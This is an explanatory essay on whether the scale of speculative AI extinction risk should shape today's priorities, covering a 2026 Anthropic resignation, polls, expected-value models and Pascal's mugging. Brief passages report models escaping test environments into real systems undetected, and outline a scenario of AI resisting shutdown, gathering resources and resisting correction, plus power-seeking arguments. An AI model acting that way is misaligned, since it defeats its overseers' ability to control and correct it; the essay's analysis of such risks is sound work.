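# Should the size of speculative long-term AI risk set today's priorities?

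## What is the dispute about?

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think future systems could kill everyone on Earth. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the dispute is about how the risk should affect priorities now. Some people argue that the possible harm is so large that preventing it should come before most other things, even though its probability is unknown. Others reply that such scenarios are too speculative to guide action, or that they draw attention away from present harms. These are harms that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as fraud, biased decisions, cyberattacks and job loss. Still others think governments, companies and funders can set many of their priorities without first settling how large the risk is.

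An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, from which humanity could recover. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that both critics and proponents use words like "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The distinction matters because someone can dismiss one kind of risk and take the other seriously. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are well worth debating.

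### The argument in autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, announced his resignation from Anthropic on the social platform X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune.

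The Next Web reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

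Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him in public. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate rather than a company forecast, and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he thinks the risk from current models is low. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Critics accused the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the dominant firms, as Axios noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

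Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from late September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More of them feared people using AI to do harm (52%) than autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on interviews with 2,140 adults days earlier, 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about as many wanted the government to protect workers, so most people wanted action on both a future danger and a present one. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI ending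 humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals after 2023 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gathered signatures for a one-sentence statement that is now the usual reference point in this dispute. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

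The sentence gives no probability, date or proposed action. It places extinction from AI alongside other large risks without ranking it above everything else, and the press release says that addressing the harms people already feel is crucial. Two people could sign it in good faith and still disagree about spending and legislation.

### What "the size of the risk" runs together

People who argue about the size of the risk are usually arguing about one of three quantities: how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, or how much a given action would change the odds. They often leave out the third, called risk reduction. Forlini made this complaint about Coxon's warning, which she thought failed to answer "the most essential question" of what anyone is supposed to do about the risk.

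The standard tool for putting the three together is expected value: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives. For an action that lowers the probability of a catastrophe, the expected benefit is

*(probability without the action − probability with it) × harm of the catastrophe.*

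In an invented case, Ana and Ben agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and both count only the roughly eight billion people alive today. They have money that could go to either AI safety research or a health programme that would certainly save 20,000 lives.

Ana thinks the research would cut the risk from 10% to 9.99%, a reduction of one in 10,000. The expected benefit is then 800,000 lives, so she funds the research. Ben thinks the field is short of good ideas and that the money would cut the risk by only one in a million. His expected benefit is 8,000 lives, so he funds the health programme. If Ben came to believe that the research would backfire, raising the risk by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner, he would count its benefit as negative.

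They agreed about likelihood and severity. Another person, Carla, puts the risk at only 1% but thinks the research would lower it to 0.99%. By this arithmetic she sides with Ana, because she expects the research to save the same 800,000 lives. So a tenfold disagreement about the danger can leave the decision unchanged, while a disagreement about whether the research works reverses it. Likelihood still limits the benefit, because no action can remove more risk than there is, so someone who puts the danger at one in a billion cannot share Ana's estimate.

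*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had argued about AI, then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Causes (what would lead to what) accounted for 40.1% of the root disagreements, forecasts for 25.7%, and values for only 11.1%. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree sharply about AI risk, but both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep up. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible and that the first failure may leave no chance to try again. Guests on one technical podcast may argue about values less than legislators or voters do, and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had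 to infer them. Still, the finding fits the case of Ana and Ben, and it suggests that people seldom disagree about how bad extinction would be.

### What kind of number is 10%?

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Insurers can calculate how often drivers crash from records of millions of drivers, but no comparable records exist for superintelligence. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance finds it about as credible as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates range from effectively zero to well above Hubinger's.

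A subjective probability can be careful and well informed, but it is not a measurement, as The Next Web pointed out about this one. Listeners may also take it to mean something the speaker did not intend. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To people outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

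The parties to a decision face deep uncertainty when nobody can justify a probability to all of them. Each party may have its own estimate, which may even be right, but they have no shared estimate on which to base the decision. This is much more of a problem for a parliament than for a person deciding alone.

### What a priority can be

Whether speculative long-term AI risk should be a priority depends on whose priority it would be and what they would have to give up. A foundation that funds research can spread its money over long shots, expect most of them to fail and stop next year. It needs only a plausible case that the work might help. A career choice is similar in one respect, because the person who takes the gamble also bears most of the loss. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before his first equity would have vested. If he believes what he says, he had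 enough reason to leave without anyone else's agreement.

Laws are different because they bind people who reject the estimate as well as people who share it, and they may be hard to repeal. A law's supporters therefore owe sceptics reasons that don't depend on a personal estimate of the risk, such as documented incidents or a burden so light that even a small risk would justify the law.

Regulators have limited time, and an hour spent on one danger can't be spent on another. A commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, argues on these grounds that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, though it accepts that they must eventually address the existential one. A rebuttal has to show that the next hour would do more good if spent on existential risk, not only that the risk is real.

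Appeals for public attention need their own standard, because most people cannot check a warning, and a false one makes the next harder to believe. Speakers owe the public an honest account of how much they know. Even people who believe a warning may not make the risk a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The interviews took place before Coxon's post, and the 6% figure may have changed since. A quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Some of them may not have thought it through, and others may have judged that neither they nor their government could reduce the risk.

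### "Speculative" and "long-term"

Critics often call the extinction scenarios speculative. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity as "very unlikely and speculative". The word covers at least two complaints: that nothing like this has happened before, and that the scenario needs many things to go wrong in sequence.

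Swoboda and colleagues describe a five-step sequence by which AI could cause a catastrophe. People fail to specify exactly what they want from an AI system. The system tries to stay switched on and gather resources, because both are useful whatever its goal. It improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It resists when people try to correct it, and it is clever enough to succeed. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% a step, the probability is about 3%. Reasonable people who differ modestly about each step can therefore reach final estimates that differ tenfold. A low estimate for this sequence also doesn't mean that the overall risk from AI is low, because there are other ways AI could cause harm. For example, someone might use it to make a biological weapon, which doesn't require superintelligence.

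Some of these links are more speculative than others, and by 2026 there was evidence for some of them. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Citing OpenAI's own retrospective, Lambert adds in Interconnects that the misbehaviour unfolded over months and that in some cases the company did not know about the hacks for weeks.

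That is real evidence that AI systems can act outside their limits without their makers noticing, but it is weaker evidence about AI in general. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes the agents behind the summer's attacks as unusual because they had hacking tools and few or no safety checks, and ran for long periods without supervision. When OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents, it found no high-severity incidents. Most of Hubinger's worry depends on runaway self-improvement, the step that has the least evidence. Lambert thinks nobody has proof that it would bring the dangers these researchers forecast.

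"Long-term" is now a more outdated description of these risks than "speculative". Coxon wrote of people in the industry who believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a post reproduced by Axios that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like today's methods, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two in *The Problem* (2024). These people may be wrong about the dates, but they are describing a near-term risk, so anyone who replies that it can be dealt with later must also dispute their timing.

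Some of the confusion arises because "long-term" can describe when a harm arrives or how long its effects last. Extinction in 2031, for example, would happen soon but have permanent effects. Someone might care about it for the sake of people alive now, everyone who would otherwise have lived later, or both.

Once these meanings are separated, two questions remain. Should the scale of a possible harm affect today's priorities when nobody can agree on its probability? If so, do the scenarios of extreme harm point to the right actions, or could people take the danger seriously and still do something useless or harmful?

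Some choices seem not to depend on the size of the risk at all. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, yet wants companies to stop making the most dangerous kind more powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society at the pace institutions change rather than the pace software does, and they favour a broad range of defences centred on society's resilience. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, a larger share than was worried about human survival.

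## How do enormous stakes become a claim on present priorities?

When Ana and Ben compared AI safety research with a health programme, they counted only people alive today. In the best-known argument for putting existential risk first, everyone who might live later counts too. There could be so many of them that a tiny improvement in humanity's chance of survival would outweigh almost anything else the same money could do.

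### The argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros) and that ten billion people could live around each star. On these assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. If future minds ran on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

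Bostrom concluded from this that someone who wants as much well-being as possible should care far more about safety than about developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now would speed up or delay their settlement by decades at most. If the future would last a billion years, raising its probability by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

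In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom left out the stars and did the sum for Earth alone. One billion people living here for another billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so cutting the risk of extinction by that much saves, in expectation,

*10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,*

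or a hundred million. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, even the one-in-a-million reduction that Ben expected from safety research would save ten billion people, and his doubts about the research would no longer affect the decision.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended the stronger view that this is usually the most important consideration. They claim that in today's most important decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. One of their examples is the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s, which they estimate cost fourteen cents per expected life saved. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has estimated that saving a life with malaria nets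 costs about $5,000.

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Humanity's future could contain vastly more people than are alive now.
2. Their lives matter as much as present lives, and a future with more good lives in it is better.
3. Extinction would destroy that future, and avoiding extinction now would secure a large part of it.
4. Some action available today would lower the risk.
5. People should compare actions by their expected value.

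Someone can accept all five premises without thinking extinction is likely, so the argument appeals to people who admit they don't know the probability. Critics have attacked every premise, and many philosophers distrust expected value when probabilities are tiny. But the claim that avoiding extinction now would secure the future gets less attention than it deserves, because it sounds so obvious.

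### What does surviving this century gain?

The philosopher David Thorstad tests that claim in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord, another philosopher. Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same probability, *r*, of going extinct in each one. If humanity gets through the present century, it has this century's value for certain, the next century's with probability 1 − *r*, the one after that with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The total is

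*v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.*

At a risk of 20% a century, survival is worth five centuries. At 2%, it is worth fifty.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the probability of surviving the century rises by *fr*. The gain is this extra probability multiplied by what survival is worth:

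*fr × v/r = fv.*

The *r* cancels out. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth fifty, so the expected gain is half a century in both cases. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but survivors can expect a shorter future because they face the same risk again in the next century.

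The gain is also limited to one century's worth of value, even if all of this century's risk is removed, whereas Bostrom's sum for Earth included ten million centuries. With ten billion lives in a century, removing a tenth of the risk would still be worth a billion lives. But removing only a trillionth of the risk would be worth a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than that.

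Ana and Carla put the risk at 10% and 1% but expected the research to lower it by the same amount. Suppose they start counting future people too, and each takes her figure to be the risk in every century. Under the model, surviving this century then gains an average of ten more centuries by Ana's figure and a hundred by Carla's. Carla therefore has ten times as much reason as Ana to pay for the research, which is odd because she thinks the danger is a tenth as large.

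The pessimists' argument still fails if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains half the value of the first century. If value instead grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 4.5 times the first century's value, but at a risk of 0.2% per century it is nearly 50,000 times. Supposing that people today could influence every later century doesn't help much either. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century would gain just five-ninths of a century's value, because most of the danger would remain.

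### If the danger is temporary

Many people who think the risk is high also think it won't last. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", a period when a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. A civilisation that survives this period is fairly safe afterwards.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one. Surviving this century is now worth 10,000 centuries, counting the present one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, so the gain is

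*0.02 × 10,000 = 200 centuries.*

With a constant risk of 20%, the same action gained a tenth of a century. The action has the same effect on the risk in both cases, but the gain is now 2,000 times larger because the forecast for later centuries has changed.

However, the forecast has to be very favourable. The table shows how many centuries' worth of value come from removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk, depending on how long the risk stays at 20% and how far it then falls. The first column of results follows from Thorstad's formula, and the others are his own figures.

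| Risk per century after the danger ends | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

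If the danger lasts one century, common sense is right again. Ana's and Carla's reductions are equally valuable, and removing a tenth of a large risk gains more than removing a tenth of a small one. So a high p(doom) supports the argument from the far future only for someone who also expects the danger to pass soon. Many people think the risk is high because technology keeps giving humanity new ways to destroy itself. To make that argument, they need a reason to believe that the more powerful technology of later centuries will be thousands of times safer.

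### Why would the risk fall?

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent that may acquire adult virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this account too thin to support the required fall in risk from 20% to 0.01%, a factor of 2,000. A united humanity, he argues, would care about at most twenty times as many people as a large country does now. A government much more patient than its voters might also lose their support.

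In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason why risk could eventually fall. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk can rise for centuries and then fall towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but doubts that it fits the dangers people fear most. In the model, consumption causes the risk, whereas the danger from AI or engineered diseases comes from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The result also depends on societies spending the right amount on safety, and each country would rather let others pay.

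Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars would be little protection from a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

The most relevant argument is that AI itself could end the danger. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a single entity might come to control civilisation and manage its existential risks. An aligned superintelligence might, for example, detect engineered diseases early and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper.

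Advanced AI is a more serious possibility than space colonies for protecting humanity from other dangers. People who fear AI usually expect it to become far more capable than any human, and a system that capable might well be able to control other dangers. The dangerous period could also be short, ending once the first such systems were safely in place.

Still, building one aligned system would not be enough. A risk of 0.01% a century means an average of one catastrophe in a million years, so the system would have to keep behaving well for an extraordinarily long time, through every repair and replacement. If several powerful systems competed, their rivalry could keep the risk high. If one system ruled alone, whoever controlled it could permanently impose a bad future, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Aligned AI might make humanity safe for a million years, but nobody has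 shown that it would.

A person who is unsure can average the two forecasts. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the one-century time of perils and a 90% chance to a permanent risk of 20% should expect to gain about 20 centuries by removing a tenth of this century's risk. With only a 1% chance of the time of perils, the expected gain is still about two centuries. Thorstad's result therefore doesn't defeat the argument for people who are willing to let an optimistic possibility dominate the average. It does show that they are relying on that possibility, and that evidence of a high risk today doesn't support it.

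### Bostrom's hundred million lives again

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that Bostrom's calculation for Earth confuses the risk in one century with the combined risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk per century must average less than about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. The reduction that Bostrom presents as tiny may therefore need to be enormous, and to be repeated by generations that nobody alive today can influence. His calculation is sound only if surviving the present danger nearly guarantees surviving the remaining centuries, as in a time of perils.

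The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to save a year of life by spending $250 billion on protection against biological threats. They assumed that the money would remove 1% of the biological risk and that a population of ten billion would otherwise last a million years. Their most favourable estimate was between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad assumes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and counts only the reduction in this century's risk, that estimate rises to between $250 and $1,000. Their least favourable estimate rises from between $31 and $1,600 to between $60,000 and $3.1 million.

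The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so on the favourable estimate biosecurity is still a good use of public money, though no longer the best one. If the total risk is only 1% a century, the favourable cost falls to between $13 and $50 per year of life, and biosecurity is again better value than the charities.

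The third mistake is that Bostrom based his population figure on how many people Earth could support, whereas demographers estimate how many there are likely to be. Birth rates have fallen below the level needed to keep a population steady in most rich countries, and they are falling elsewhere. According to Thorstad, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world settled at 1.66 births per woman and stayed there, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves 300 lives instead of a hundred million.

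Geruso and Spears's work appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad. In another chapter, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that if the population is going to shrink, a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people by between a hundredth and a tenth as much as extinction would, or even more. This matters for priorities because it brings catastrophic risks much closer in scale to existential ones, and governments have far more experience preventing wars and famines.

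Assuming a constant birth rate for centuries takes a lot of confidence. Thorstad considers whether the rate might recover because groups with large families become a bigger share of humanity, or because technology makes raising children easier. He doubts both, since birth rates are falling in those groups too, and washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. Digital minds are harder to dismiss as a source of large future populations, because people could program them to multiply and they might fill far more of the available space than humans ever would. Thorstad notes that anyone who values such populations may want to put their safety ahead of that of future humans, which would be an odd conclusion for an argument about saving humanity.

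He also argues that if earlier estimates overlooked three factors this large, there are probably others that nobody has thought of. This weakens the reply that one should simply average over the possibilities, because people can only average over the ones they know about.

### Will the effects last?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney built a more detailed model to examine a related worry, that later events will erase the effects of whatever people achieve now. A foundation with $1 million, for example, could spend it on public health in poor countries, which Tarsney credits with 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years.

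Two kinds of event could cancel the benefit of reducing the risk. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place anyway, so that the loss would have been temporary. Tarsney gives these events a constant yearly rate, *r*, starting a thousand years from now. The chance that none has happened *t* years after that is *e*^(−*rt*), which shrinks steadily as time passes. The expected benefit is

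*p × the total, over all later years, of (the value of civilisation in year t) × e^(−rt),*

where *p* is the amount by which the money raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years.

Tarsney deliberately chooses a very low value for *p*. He supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of it by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

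If humanity stays on Earth and continues to enjoy six billion years of healthy life each year, the benefit is roughly *p* × 6 billion ÷ *r*. This exceeds the 10,000 healthy years from public health only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year, or one cancelling event every 80 million years. The limit is much higher if humanity settles space. Tarsney supposes that people spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light and that 300 million of them live around each star. The number of people then grows roughly with the cube of time, and the benefit exceeds that of public health if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, about 1.3% a century.

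These thresholds depend heavily on his cautious inputs. If $1 million could lower the risk by one in ten billion, and life in the solar system became a hundred times more valuable, reducing the risk would be the better choice even without space settlement, as long as *r* stayed below 0.006 a year, or about a 45% risk per century.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the inputs. He gives space settlement a probability of at least one in a thousand. If it happens, he gives another one-in-a-thousand chance that the civilisation is so stable that *r* is at most one in a million a year. That one-in-a-million combination is enough to make the expected benefit 47 times that of the health programme. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers use whole stars to run happy digital minds raises the multiple to more than a hundred billion.

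Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For everyone else, the case may depend on facts that nobody knows. He says that on some plausible views, the advantage of longtermist spending could come from possibilities with a combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁸. One reviewer of his paper thought the most extravagant scenarios might deserve a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls that overconfident but accepts that the evidence cannot settle the matter. He also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions, because later events can cancel the effects of present efforts.

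Thorstad reran the model with slower space settlement. If each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends people to the next star, about five light years away, humanity expands at 0.5% of the speed of light. The threshold for *r* drops almost tenfold, to 0.0000145 a year. At the rate where Tarsney's two options were equally good, public health is now 500 times better than the alternative.

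The two philosophers disagree less than this suggests. A permanent extinction risk of 20% a century is about 0.0022 a year, far above both of Tarsney's original thresholds, so the case for prioritising the far future fails his test too if risk stays that high. In both models, the far future can dominate today's decisions only if there is some chance that civilisation will become very safe.

### From existential risk to AI

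These sums aren't specific to AI, so to make AI a priority, a longtermist must also show that it accounts for a large share of the total risk. In the constant-risk model, reducing the risk from AI by a fraction *f* gains *f* × *v* × AI's share of the total. If AI accounts for half the total risk, reducing the risk from AI by a tenth gains a twentieth of a century.

In his chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Joseph Carlsmith argues for giving AI risk a large share of present priorities. He argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe agents, in his view, will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and some of the unsafe ones will seek power until humanity has lost control. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that nobody has shown that AI systems would pursue power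 to a catastrophic degree. Many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century, so he thinks these doubts could make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes.

Thorstad's earlier arithmetic complicates that conclusion. If AI is less dangerous than Carlsmith thinks, work on AI safety is less valuable, but humanity can also expect a longer future, which makes preventing other catastrophes more valuable. A longtermist who came to share his doubts might therefore move money from AI to pandemics or nuclear war before moving any to reducing poverty.

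### People who might never exist

Every calculation so far counts a happy life that never begins as a loss. Some philosophers, including Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, reject this. They think making people happy is good, but creating more happy people does not make the world better, since nobody is worse off for never having existed. Others fear that future lives would contain too much suffering to be worth creating. Anyone who holds either view can set aside the 10¹⁶ lives without disputing any of the probabilities. They may still have good reason to prevent extinction for the sake of people already alive.

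A longtermist might answer that nobody can be certain how much unborn people count. If we average over moral theories, even a small chance that unborn people count fully could make their numbers outweigh every other consideration. Tarsney raises this possibility but notes that philosophers disagree about whether to average over moral theories as we do over facts.

Bostrom considered the view that only existing people, and those who will come to exist anyway, matter. He estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. That loss was in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not dominate every other priority. But he also saw at least a 1% chance that technology would let some people then alive survive long enough to enjoy the wealth of a settled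 universe. Someone who cares only about existing people must then weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that many of them will die of old age while they wait. This can favour building a dangerous technology sooner, whereas counting all possible future lives gives a strong reason to delay it for the sake of safety.

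## Should a tiny chance of enormous harm carry so much weight?

Someone who averages over every possible future can end up basing decisions mainly on futures that will almost certainly never happen. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that any chance of eternal happiness made it worth betting on God. In the mugging, a stranger asks for money and promises an enormous but finite reward or threatens an enormous but finite harm.

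### Three muggers

In the original version, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers too big to write out. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

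Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, worried about how a machine would respond to a stranger who demanded five dollars and threatened to harm a vast number of people if refused. One way to make Occam's razor precise is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. But a very short description can name a colossal number, so the number of threatened victims can grow far faster than the threat's probability shrinks. A person would laugh and walk away, but an AI that strictly followed the calculation would pay. It might even neglect everyone on Earth for the sake of the stranger's imaginary victims. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he would sooner have doubted his grasp of rationality than paid.

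Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, wrote the story as a dialogue with a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to bargain. He offers to repay 2,000 times what is in Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses, because he doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then claims he can use magic to grant any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he can, and that he will keep any promise he makes, at one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days for it. The expected gain is

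*10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days,*

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if it is one, is to settle on a probability before the mugger names the prize. He also counts every extra happy day as much as the first, so the mugger can always promise enough to outweigh his doubts. Pascal did better when he gave less credence to a bigger promise. If the chance that anyone can affect 10ⁿ people is only about one in 10ⁿ, raising the promise gains the mugger nothing. But people who followed this rule could almost never believe that they could affect a vast number of lives, even if they could.

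*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, gives a version of the mugging that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes his beer also develops vaccines and could stop the plague if it weren't £2 short on its electricity bill, and he asks Pascal to buy him a pint. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the chance that the brewery story is true at one in a million, for a combined chance of one in a quadrillion. But the stranger has also given him research on existential risk, including Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. By these figures, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

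Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, but £2 would still buy a tenth of a life, which is very good value. He would have had a stronger objection if he had used Thorstad's model. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century and a billion people are alive at any time, £2 buys only about four hours of life. That is £4,000 for a year of life, about fifty times what the best health charities need. The mugger's argument works only because Pascal allows a 1% chance that humanity will last a billion years.

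After Pascal pays, the mugger tells him that every other choice he makes will be a mugging too. If Pascal drives to one shop, he passes an important diplomatic building and might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a nuclear peace treaty. Pascal counters that the same shop's calming blue packaging might stop a future leader from making a rash decision. The mugger replies that the two stories are unlikely to balance exactly, and that with so many lives at stake, the slightest imbalance should decide where Pascal shops. Pascal can't escape this problem by refusing to deal with strangers, because it also arises in everyday choices like shopping.

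### Which chance is tiny?

An argument about AI can depend on a tiny chance that a catastrophe will happen, that the future it destroys would have been vast, or that a particular person's action will prevent the catastrophe. People who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging often don't say which of these chances they mean.

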